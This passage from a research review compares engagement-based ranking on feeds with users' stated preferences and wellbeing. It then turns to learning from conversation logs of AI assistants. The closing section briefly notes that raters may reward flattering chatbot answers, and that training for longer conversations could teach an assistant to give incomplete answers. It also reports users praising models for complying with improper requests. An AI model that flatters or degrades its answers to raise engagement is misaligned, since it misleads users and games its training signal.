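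Suggesting breaks can also help a developer tell whether content is moreish. In the model, a suggested break is an item that doesn't appeal to system 1, has little value and leaves the user's interest unchanged. Mixing items averages their parameters. If the app replaces one item in ten with a break for which p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1, the benefit rises from 1 to 1.3 when the other content has p = 0.8. When the other content has p = 0.5, the benefit falls from 4 to 3.1, because the break mostly interrupts things the user wanted to watch. If many users leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. The developer could also introduce autoplay and see which kinds of video gain the most viewing. If celebrity gossip gains much more than science videos, it is probably more moreish.

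Each thumbnail on a menu is another chance to appeal to system 1. If each does so independently with probability 0.2, a page with one thumbnail appeals to system 1 20 per cent of the time and a page with five does so 67 per cent of the time. A developer who chooses the number of thumbnails by engagement will therefore often show too many. But Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions, because a user who fears getting drawn in may become choosier and leave sooner.

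All of these inferences depend on the model, which its designers did not fit to any real log. It assumes that items are independent and that the user correctly predicts how much a visit will benefit her. Replacing the sudden loss of interest with a gradual one complicates the formulas but leads to similar behaviour.

### Misleading engagement without impulses

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study users who always choose what is best for them. On each visit, the app shows two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else, whichever has the highest utility at that moment. As in the logit model, utility is a stable value plus a random part. The stable value of doing something else is 0, and that of a popular item is 1 for everyone. In this illustration, a niche item has a stable value of 99 for one user in a hundred and −1 for everyone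 else, which averages to zero across users.

| | Two popular items | One popular and one niche item |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an ordinary user picks an item | 84% | 76% |
| Probability that a niche fan picks an item | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Average utility of an ordinary user | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average utility of a niche fan | 1.9 | 99 |

For the fan, the niche item raises utility about fiftyfold but raises the probability of a click by only 16 percentage points. A click counts once whether the user slightly prefers the item or loves it. On a single visit, two popular items produce the most clicks, but one popular and one niche item produce more utility on average.

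A developer who plans ahead could show niche items for a while to find the fans. If one user in a hundred is a fan and the developer values each visit at 99 per cent of the one before, this would gain more in clicks than it lost. But Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, never showing niche items maximises engagement. The log then contains no choices involving these items, so it can't be used to identify the fans.

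Their alternative is to show one item of each kind, then switch to two popular items if a user's choices lower the probability that she is a fan below its starting value. With the same 99 per cent discounting, and as fans become very rare, this lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent compared with showing only popular items. For a developer who cares only about the current visit, engagement would fall by 10.6 per cent and utility would rise by 29.3 per cent. So a patient developer can greatly improve average utility while losing almost no engagement, and without measuring utility.

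The size of that gain depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more as they become rarer, which keeps their contribution to the average at about 1. If one user in a hundred were a fan but valued niche items at only 5, average utility would rise by less than 2 per cent. Using an average also means that one person's enormous gain can make up for many people's small losses. Besbes and colleagues found similar results in simulations where the values varied more smoothly and the developer didn't know them in advance, but again only when a small minority valued niche items highly. They have not tested the model on real users. Clicks are a poor measure of how much someone likes an item, regardless of these numbers.

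### Inferring benefit from return times

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either uses the platform or stays away for good. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) instead model how often she visits as depending on her earlier sessions. They assume that a useful session gives her a lasting reason to return, while the appeal of a merely tempting one soon fades.

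They describe her visits as a Hawkes process, a self-exciting point process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Her rate of returning at any moment is

μ + Σ (a·f·exp(−f·s) + b·g·exp(−g·s)), where the sum runs over all her past sessions

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, s is the time since the session, and a and b are the average numbers of extra visits that the session triggers through its moreishness and its utility. The effect of moreishness fades at rate f and the effect of utility at rate g, and the model assumes that f is larger than g. Both a and b depend on what she watched. The user has one vector for moreishness and another for utility, and the model compares each with the average vector of the session's items.

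In this example, f = 4 and g = 1, as in the researchers' simulations, and time is in days. A mostly moreish session has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, while a mostly useful one has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after the moreish session | Extra visits per day after the useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

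Each session directly triggers half a visit on average, so the timing of those visits distinguishes the sessions, but their number does not. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, return times determine both of the user's vectors and all the rates, provided that f and g differ. The developer must already have a vector for every item, and the user's sessions must be varied enough to cover all the characteristics those vectors describe. What she sees must also not depend on when she visited before. Most feeds break this last condition because their recommenders update after each visit.

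The researchers tested the method only on data they generated from the model. Its estimates improved with more data, but those of the user's two vectors became very poor when f and g were equal. Ranking items by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking them by combined utility and moreishness, as a stand-in for engagement, could also do well when the two vectors were aligned, but achieved little more than half the maximum utility when they were even slightly opposed.

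The amount of data the method needs is a serious obstacle. To study the effect of the gap between f and g, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling users who behave alike, which makes the method more practical but loses some of the differences between those users.

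### Returning out of habit

The proof separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but it doesn't show that the slow one is benefit to the user. Agarwal and colleagues think it is, because they expect people to get bored with sessions that offer only stimulation. They also cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together.

Habit could reverse this. Suppose the woman with the video app gets nothing from football quarrels, but watching them every night gets her into the habit of opening the app at breakfast, as she did at 07:12. If that habit takes weeks to fade, the method will attribute her return visits to utility and recommend more quarrels. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. They expect return times to be a better guide than engagement for users in aggregate, but they haven't tested this.

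Benefit can also be short-lived, or remove the reason to come back. Someone who finds a job through a job site no longer needs the site. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, point out that a Hawkes process can represent only excitation, so a session can never make the next visit less likely. In their own model, visits use up a user's interest, which recovers when she takes a break. The model uses ecologists' predator-prey equations, with visits as the predators and interest as the prey. If a system pushes for too many visits, it exhausts the interest they depend on. This explains why a satisfied user might stay away for a while, but Saig and Rosenfeld use the model to maximise long-run visits, not to measure benefit.

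Kleinberg and colleagues' model also depends on users visiting deliberately. With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.9, a session would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so system 2 would never open the app. If she opens it out of habit, she has the session anyway and incurs the loss. The developer then sees neither the sudden departure that should have been a warning nor the drop in the number of visitors. The researchers distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets from future use, and leave habits to later work.

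*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who can form habits. Each user chooses between social media, healthy activities and waiting by combining two estimates of an action's value, one from planning ahead and one from habit, which builds up as actions bring rewards. Long sessions can lead to harmful after-effects. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly ended up choosing the short-term reward too often, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform.

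In that simulation, the users who kept coming back were largely the ones who were harmed. Return visits can therefore indicate harm rather than benefit, but the simulation doesn't show how often they do on a real service, because the researchers chose the users' rewards and the strength of their habits. Turner and colleagues found some evidence of habit in real Twitter data, where it helped to explain when people posted, although posting is not the same as opening an app.

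Livella and colleagues also tried a recommender with two modules, one rewarded when users accept a recommendation and the other when they avoid content. Training both modules on every interaction greatly reduced the addictive pattern. When the modules learned separately, many users eventually left the platform.

A developer could check whether visits are deliberate by asking a random sample of users, as they open the app, whether they meant to open it. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that if more people switch on break reminders while engagement rises, the platform is probably raising engagement to its users' detriment. This sign can appear even when people return compulsively, because they can set a reminder in a calm moment.

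### Separating temptation from enrichment

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses ratings as well as behaviour. In the model, each item has two attributes for a given user: enrichment, which is its real value to her, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect her choices and her ratings, but in different proportions.

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

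rating score = r × enrichment + (1 − r) × temptation

The central assumption is that r is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. A developer who knows c and r can calculate both attributes from the two scores. With c = 0.25 and r = 0.75, a tutorial with a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5 has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2.

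The same scores would also fit c = 0 and r = 1, with an enrichment of 6.5 and a temptation of 3.5, so one user's choices and ratings don't determine the weights. Anwar and colleagues narrow the possibilities by describing all users and items with short vectors, and they estimate everything together.

Their model also includes what the user would do if she chose nothing on the platform. Suppose this alternative has a choice score of 5 and is either online gambling, with an enrichment of 1, or going to bed, with an enrichment of 9.

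| Item the app shows | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What she gains if the alternative is gambling | What she gains if the alternative is bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Documentary | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Football quarrel | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |

If she would otherwise gamble, the tutorial is a bad recommendation because she won't watch it. The documentary is less enriching but tempting enough to keep her from gambling. If she would otherwise go to bed, the tutorial is the best choice because she won't watch it and will go to sleep instead. One of the researchers had a similar experience after renting *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returning it unwatched after four months and finally seeing it on a 15-hour flight.

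The main theorem applies to a developer who knows everything except which alternative is available at the moment. On each occasion, the app should recommend the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, counting both what happens if the user accepts it and what happens if she doesn't. Planning further ahead doesn't improve the result. An additional recommendation can do harm, since a tempting item may draw her away from a better one.

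In practice, the developer has to estimate how tempting the alternatives are. Anwar and colleagues assume that the alternatives' choice scores follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to their enrichment, and that short surveys can reveal their average enrichment. That seems optimistic, because the same user's alternative may be sleep one evening and gambling another.

In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, the researchers' method gave users more enrichment than four simpler methods, even when it had to estimate the attributes. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking them by temptation worked better than ranking them by enrichment, because it kept users away from the less enriching alternatives.

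They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. The ratings are real, but the data don't include which films people saw recommended or chose from, so the researchers simulated that part. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. They then treated the fitted model as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their method again did best. This was expected because they had proved that the method is optimal for people who behave as the model describes. The test therefore doesn't show whether real viewers are tempted in this way or would be better off with the method.

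The assumption about ratings has some independent support. Anwar and colleagues cite a Twitter study in which users were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected by engagement. They limit their model to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch, so it fits the menu in the woman's video app better than the feed that starts each clip for her.

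### Anchoring other signals to a trusted one

A developer may trust one rare signal more than all the others and use it to interpret them. Anwar and colleagues write that *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) uses such "anchor" signals to estimate value, and they give a "show me less of this" button as an example.

A simple version shows why an anchor helps. If a user presses the button only on clips she doesn't value, and on 2 per cent of those whatever else she did with them, the developer can divide the rate of presses by 2 per cent to find the share of clips she didn't value.

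| What she did with the clip | Rate of presses | Implied share of clips she didn't value |
|---|---|---|
| Watched to the end | 0.4% | 20% |
| Closed it within three seconds | 1.6% | 80% |

The developer can now interpret her behaviour on clips where she didn't press the button, which are the great majority. Without knowing the 2 per cent figure, the developer can't calculate the shares, but can still tell that she is four times as likely not to value a clip that she closes quickly. This version doesn't need a theory of impulses or planning, and it doesn't assume that returning is deliberate.

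It assumes that people are equally likely to press the button on a clip they don't value, whatever they did with it. If they are more willing to press it after watching a bad clip to the end, and do so for 4 per cent of the finished clips they don't value, then the 0.4 per cent press rate means that they didn't value 10 per cent of finished clips, not 20. Researchers can't detect this difference from the log, because it doesn't record which clips people valued. They could detect it with a separate survey if its answers were more reliable than the button presses.

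The choice of anchor also determines what counts as value. A user who loves football may press "show me less" because she has seen enough for one evening. Or she may never press it on the quarrels that keep her up, because she enjoys each of them. An anchor that records immediate irritation can't correct for regret the next morning. Besbes and colleagues also note that Milli, Belli and Hardt's method estimates whether a user values an item, not how much. It could identify the niche items that a fan likes, once the app had shown her some, but it would not distinguish a value of 99 from a value of 1.

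## Experiments that compare engagement with what users say they want

The models in the previous section show how engagement and user benefit can differ, but not how often they do. Measuring this requires a second source of evidence about the same users. Some researchers ask people about the posts in their own feeds. Others change the feed, or pay people to use it less, and compare what people then do with what they report.

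### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's personalised timeline ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, retweet or otherwise engage, while the chronological timeline contained the latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

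A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each participant's ranked timeline while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten latest tweets for the chronological timeline. The chronological timeline reflects users' deliberate choice of whom to follow, so if the ranked timeline is angrier, their taste in accounts can't be the whole explanation.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. They judged the emotions of each tweet's author and reported their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group (the opposing side), and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

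| Judgement | Tweets compared | Ranked timeline against chronological, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | All | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed | Political | +0.75 |
| Sadness the author expressed | All | +0.22 |
| Anxiety the author expressed | All | +0.23 |
| Anger the reader felt | All | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt | Political | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | All | +0.12 |
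| Partisanship | Political | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an out-group | Political | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own side | Political | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | Political | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | All | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | Political | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the answers varied within the chronological timeline. If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a randomly chosen tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the ranking made no difference.

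The last two rows compare the ranking with stated preferences. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. The most likely explanation is that the ranking chose non-political tweets fairly well and political ones badly. The audit therefore supports the claim that ranking by engagement shows people political tweets they don't want, but not the same claim about tweets in general.

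The ranked timeline left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because a platform wants its users to return. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets from their text alone, so the extra anger and hostility don't depend on how participants read the tweets.

The audit didn't record which of these tweets each person would have clicked on. The evidence that the ranking suited users' behaviour comes from Twitter's own randomised tests, in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. The audit's sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, with 53 per cent aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent in the survey.

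### A timeline rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of each user's twenty or so, breaking ties at random. The rebuilt timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the ranked one. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

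However, the rebuilt timeline became less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. It also did not detectably improve readers' views of the other side compared with the ranked timeline. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could therefore show them more of what they already believe.

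In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, the bias towards users' own group largely disappeared when the researchers asked users what they wanted to see. In politics, however, people seem to prefer their own side even on reflection.

The small pool of tweets may be part of the problem. A user might welcome a polite tweet from the other side, but the ranking had chosen about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, and few of them may have been polite. The results also depend on how the researchers break ties. If a user says "yes" to 14 tweets, four of which attack the other side, choosing ten at random keeps about three of the attacks on average, while choosing the ten least hostile removes all four. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing users more tweets from their own side. This rule adds the researchers' view of a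 good feed, but only when choosing among tweets the user rated equally.

### Stated values and the feed on X

People can also state preferences more generally, by saying what matters to them in life. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. It used a psychological theory with 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature.

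A browser extension collected each user's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and the posts from accounts the user followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post from a followed account into the ranked feed. X tended to promote posts about tradition, societal security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring and nature.

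The researchers compared these results with users' values by calculating rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the values by how much X promoted them gives the same order as ranking them by how much the user cared about them. A correlation of −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' values. This correlation is weak, but it should be positive for a feed that is supposed to pick out what users care about.

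| Values compared with users' own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promoted, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The party gap appeared in both studies, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive in the second, so the negative result is solid only for Democrats.

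Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they sometimes reply to argue with posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a rough illustration, if a user gives 93 likes and 7 replies, and each reply counts as much as 27 likes, the replies contribute 189 of 282 points, or about two thirds. If an analyst treats an angry reply as a wish for similar posts, the user would see more of them and might reply again.

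This explanation fits the figures but is far from proven. The engagement analysis used 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8 per cent) were replies. The study was also observational, and posts that are popular across the platform tend to express values closer to Republicans' values, which could cause some of the party gap without any angry replies. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite.

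X's ranking may have changed since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the ranking once favoured replies. He wrote that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, this is better evidence for the role of replies than the correlations are, but he published no data with the claim.

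A mismatch between a tweet and someone's values is also weaker evidence that they don't want to see it than their saying so directly. A nurse who puts caring first may still want to read about border security. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by letting people choose how much weight each value should have in their feed. In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could use these controls to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds of this kind could become "value echo chambers", the same drawback Milli and colleagues found with political tweets.

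### Changing the feed for weeks or months

The studies above compare what different rankings would show. Field experiments give people a different feed and record what happens. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023.

At the start, 76 per cent of participants were using the ranked feed, but it was the default, so this is weak evidence of what they preferred. The other 24 per cent had presumably switched to the chronological feed. When the researchers moved some of this group to the ranked feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 SD compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 82 per cent of those moved reported using X at least as much as before, against 77 per cent of those who stayed. Moving people from the ranked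 feed to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

People who had apparently opted out of the ranked feed used X more when they got it back. They may have found the feed hard to resist even though they would have preferred not to have it. Or they may have rejected it too hastily and found that it had improved. Neither switch had a significant effect on reported well-being, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

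The experiment also shows a weakness in using the chronological timeline as a baseline. People who got the ranked feed started following some of the political activists it showed them, and kept following them after switching it off. Whom a user follows therefore depends partly on earlier rankings. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could make the two timelines in their audit more alike than if ranking had never influenced whom people followed.

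Rankings designed for a purpose other than engagement can have mixed effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts. One ranking moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, a second also moved down posts with insults and moral outrage, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties or to challenge political stereotypes.

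On average, the new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking therefore didn't maximize active time, at least on the desktop computers the experiment covered. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, but an index of how people described their recent experiences on social media worsened by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

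These rankings followed the researchers' ideas about what is good for society, not users' requests, so the experiment doesn't test ranking posts by stated preferences. It shows that users can report a worse experience with a feed designed to be better than one ranked by engagement. The effects were small, and because they were measured over all five rankings together, they don't show that the same people who spent more time on X had worse experiences.

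### Quality signals and long-run retention

A company may accept that users dislike some of what they click on but doubt that it can afford to show them something else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on this from published and leaked documents and from a workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven platforms. The paper distinguishes engagement with individual items from retention (whether users keep choosing to open the platform).

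Their clearest examples concern quality scores, which rate an item as clickbait or informative, for example, regardless of who sees it. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, and YouTube started to demote videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality scores | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
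| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | Watch time recovers after three months and rises above the comparison group's |

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would probably have favoured clickbait in both cases.

The public evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with long-term retention, but others were not, depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. The predictions are also rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation.

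Negative feedback can improve ranking even when users rarely give it. When Facebook added signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to its ranking in 2022, a survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. This is evidence that using one kind of explicit feedback can improve results measured by another, as developers who use an anchor signal hope.

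None of these results proves that users benefited. Quality scores often come from paid raters or classifiers trained on their judgements, and people can return to a platform out of habit. But the two long tests undermine one argument for using short-term engagement, which is that it is the best available guide to whether users will keep coming back.

### Whether people endorse their own use

Even with a better ranking, people could still spend more time on their phones than they want. Researchers can study this by paying some people to deactivate their accounts for a while and comparing them with people who keep using theirs. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) cites experiments by Mosquera and colleagues and by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow as evidence that social media use can reduce well-being.

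When users are paid to deactivate an app, their choices can conflict with the benefits they report. If a woman demands $50 to give up an app for a month, a revealed-preference analyst would say that a month of the app is worth $50 to her. If she then feels better without it, she may have overestimated its value, or the app may give her something that questions about mood don't cover, such as news of her friends. Because deactivation removes the whole app at once, it can't show which posts or features made her feel worse.

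Allcott and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with about 2,000 American adults at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. An app on their phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

The first was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour people cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. The researchers take this as a sign of habit, meaning that using an app less now reduces demand for it later.

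The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and people usually couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. An analyst who looked only at the logs of people without limits would have counted those 22 minutes as time they wanted to spend.

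Both groups reported fewer symptoms of smartphone addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. The bonus group also scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate and avoid distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The limits directly remove 22 minutes a day, and lower use also weakens the habit, which lowers use further. Their main estimate is a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. This depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, and the sample was people who had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The estimate leaves 69 per cent of use unexplained by self-control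 problems, so it doesn't support the view that most time on these apps is compulsive.

### How far to trust what people say

Researchers have good reasons to prefer behaviour to survey answers. People may give answers that make them look thoughtful, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale when asking whether something was "worth your time", because that is an easy standard to meet. When people rate chatbots, they may reward answers that flatter them.

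A company can also choose its question to get a particular result. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Settings are also imperfect evidence of what users want, because many people keep the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes when they had to turn this option on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

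People can also be wrong about themselves and their feeds. In Epstein and colleagues' study, participants thought on average that X promoted values slightly similar to their own, but the measured correlation was negative. In Allcott and colleagues' study, participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use of the apps, but only by about 4 per cent.

The strongest behavioural evidence for ranked feeds comes from experiments in which platforms removed the ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a largely chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months in 2020. Several platforms ran such experiments for months or years, and users with chronological feeds continued to spend less time and return less often, and were more likely to leave the platform. Weak self-control probably doesn't explain all of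 this, because a chronological feed can bury a friend's important news under fifty posts from a newspaper.

But these experiments compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, not with a feed built from what users say they want. A person can prefer the ranked feed to the chronological one and still want fewer angry political posts in it. The ranked feeds in these tests also included quality scores and other adjustments, so their success can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

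The doubts about surveys affect some findings more than others. Tired respondents would have given noisier answers in the Twitter audit, but tiredness can't easily explain a difference between the timelines, because the survey mixed their tweets in random order. The wish to look good is a more serious problem, because it could have led people to reject angry political tweets that they secretly enjoy. The −0.18 SD for political tweets may therefore overstate how little people wanted them. The finding that the ranked timeline contained more anger and hostility doesn't depend on stated wishes, and GPT-4's labels support it.

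Epstein and colleagues' findings are more vulnerable to misreporting, because few people will say in a survey that they don't value caring. But the values people reported matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, so their answers weren't only an attempt to look good. The mismatch between those values and what X promoted is therefore credible, at least for Democrats, but the explanation based on replies still needs an experiment.

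The time limits are the strongest evidence because setting one is behaviour. Someone who sets a limit gives up the chance to scroll that evening, which is a bigger sacrifice than ticking a box. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, so an app that only offered the option would probably have a smaller effect. People could loosen the limits for the following day, had weeks of experience with them, and mostly kept them. This makes it harder to argue that the limits stopped people from doing what they wanted, though someone who trusts the choice made at night over the one made in the morning can still argue it.

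## Logs of conversations with AI assistants

A log of conversations with an AI assistant contains some stated preferences because users type what they want, whereas a feed's log has none unless surveys are added. The man in the earlier example asked whether to resign before finding another job, while the woman never told her video app anything. His second message responded to the answer he had just read. Users often correct an answer in this way, accept it or ask for more, so their next message can show what was wrong with the answer.

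In other respects, a developer can learn less from a chat log. The assistant usually shows one answer at a time, so the log doesn't record the choices between answers that a revealed preference test needs. Session length is even harder to interpret than it is in a feed. As in WildChat, a conversation that stops after one reply may be a success or a failure, and one with forty messages can be a novel in progress or repeated attempts to fix the same bug. Training an assistant to prolong conversations might teach it to give incomplete answers.

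### Four signals and their rival readings

Suppose that the man's assistant also lets him edit the resignation letter on the screen, and that he types "thanks" before he copies it.

| What he did | One reading | Another reading | What could help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again in other words, adding that his manager is hostile | The balanced reply missed what mattered | The reply was sound, but he hoped for a different verdict | Whether he disputes anything in the reply |
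| Deleted a sentence that blames the manager | The sentence was false or badly written | It was true, but he prefers to be discreet | Whether he makes similar edits to other letters |
| Wrote "thanks" | The letter helped him | He is polite, or pleased that the assistant took his side | What he thinks of the letter a week later |
| Did not answer the advice to sleep on it | He went to bed | He ignored the advice and sent the letter | Asking him the next day |

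If he rephrased his question because the balanced reply missed the point, the assistant should have asked about the manager. But if he was hoping for a different verdict, it should have kept to its answer.

People also praise answers that a developer wouldn't want to encourage. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where visitors compare models. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. The researchers also read examples and found users praising a model for not refusing an improper request and, in LMSYS, praising it to coax it into a harmful task. But in WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written, which suggests that many users were thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding question.

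Developers often leave out users' silence because it is so ambiguous. The training methods in this section use what users write, edit or point at, so they get no information from someone who reads one answer and closes the window. This leaves out many of the most satisfied users, as well as those who gave up.

### From the next message to a training pair

*WildFeedback* (2024) describes a procedure that finds feedback in users' messages, uses it to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and trains a model on the pairs. Later work has built on this procedure.

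A user may give feedback by rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to fix it, asking for something that is missing, or praising the answer. Researchers often call all of these implicit feedback, although a user who writes "you forgot the date" is deliberately judging the answer. Liu and colleagues found that in long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and that little of it was praise.

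Finding these messages automatically is difficult. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label them too. For every 100 messages with feedback, the model found about 36 and wrongly flagged about 23 others. Newer models may do better, but even the human annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was.

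To build a pair, the developer gives a model the question, the first answer and the user's complaint, and asks for a better answer. The new answer becomes the preferred one and the old answer the rejected one. Many developers then train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p⁺/p₀⁺) − ln(p⁻/p₀⁻)])

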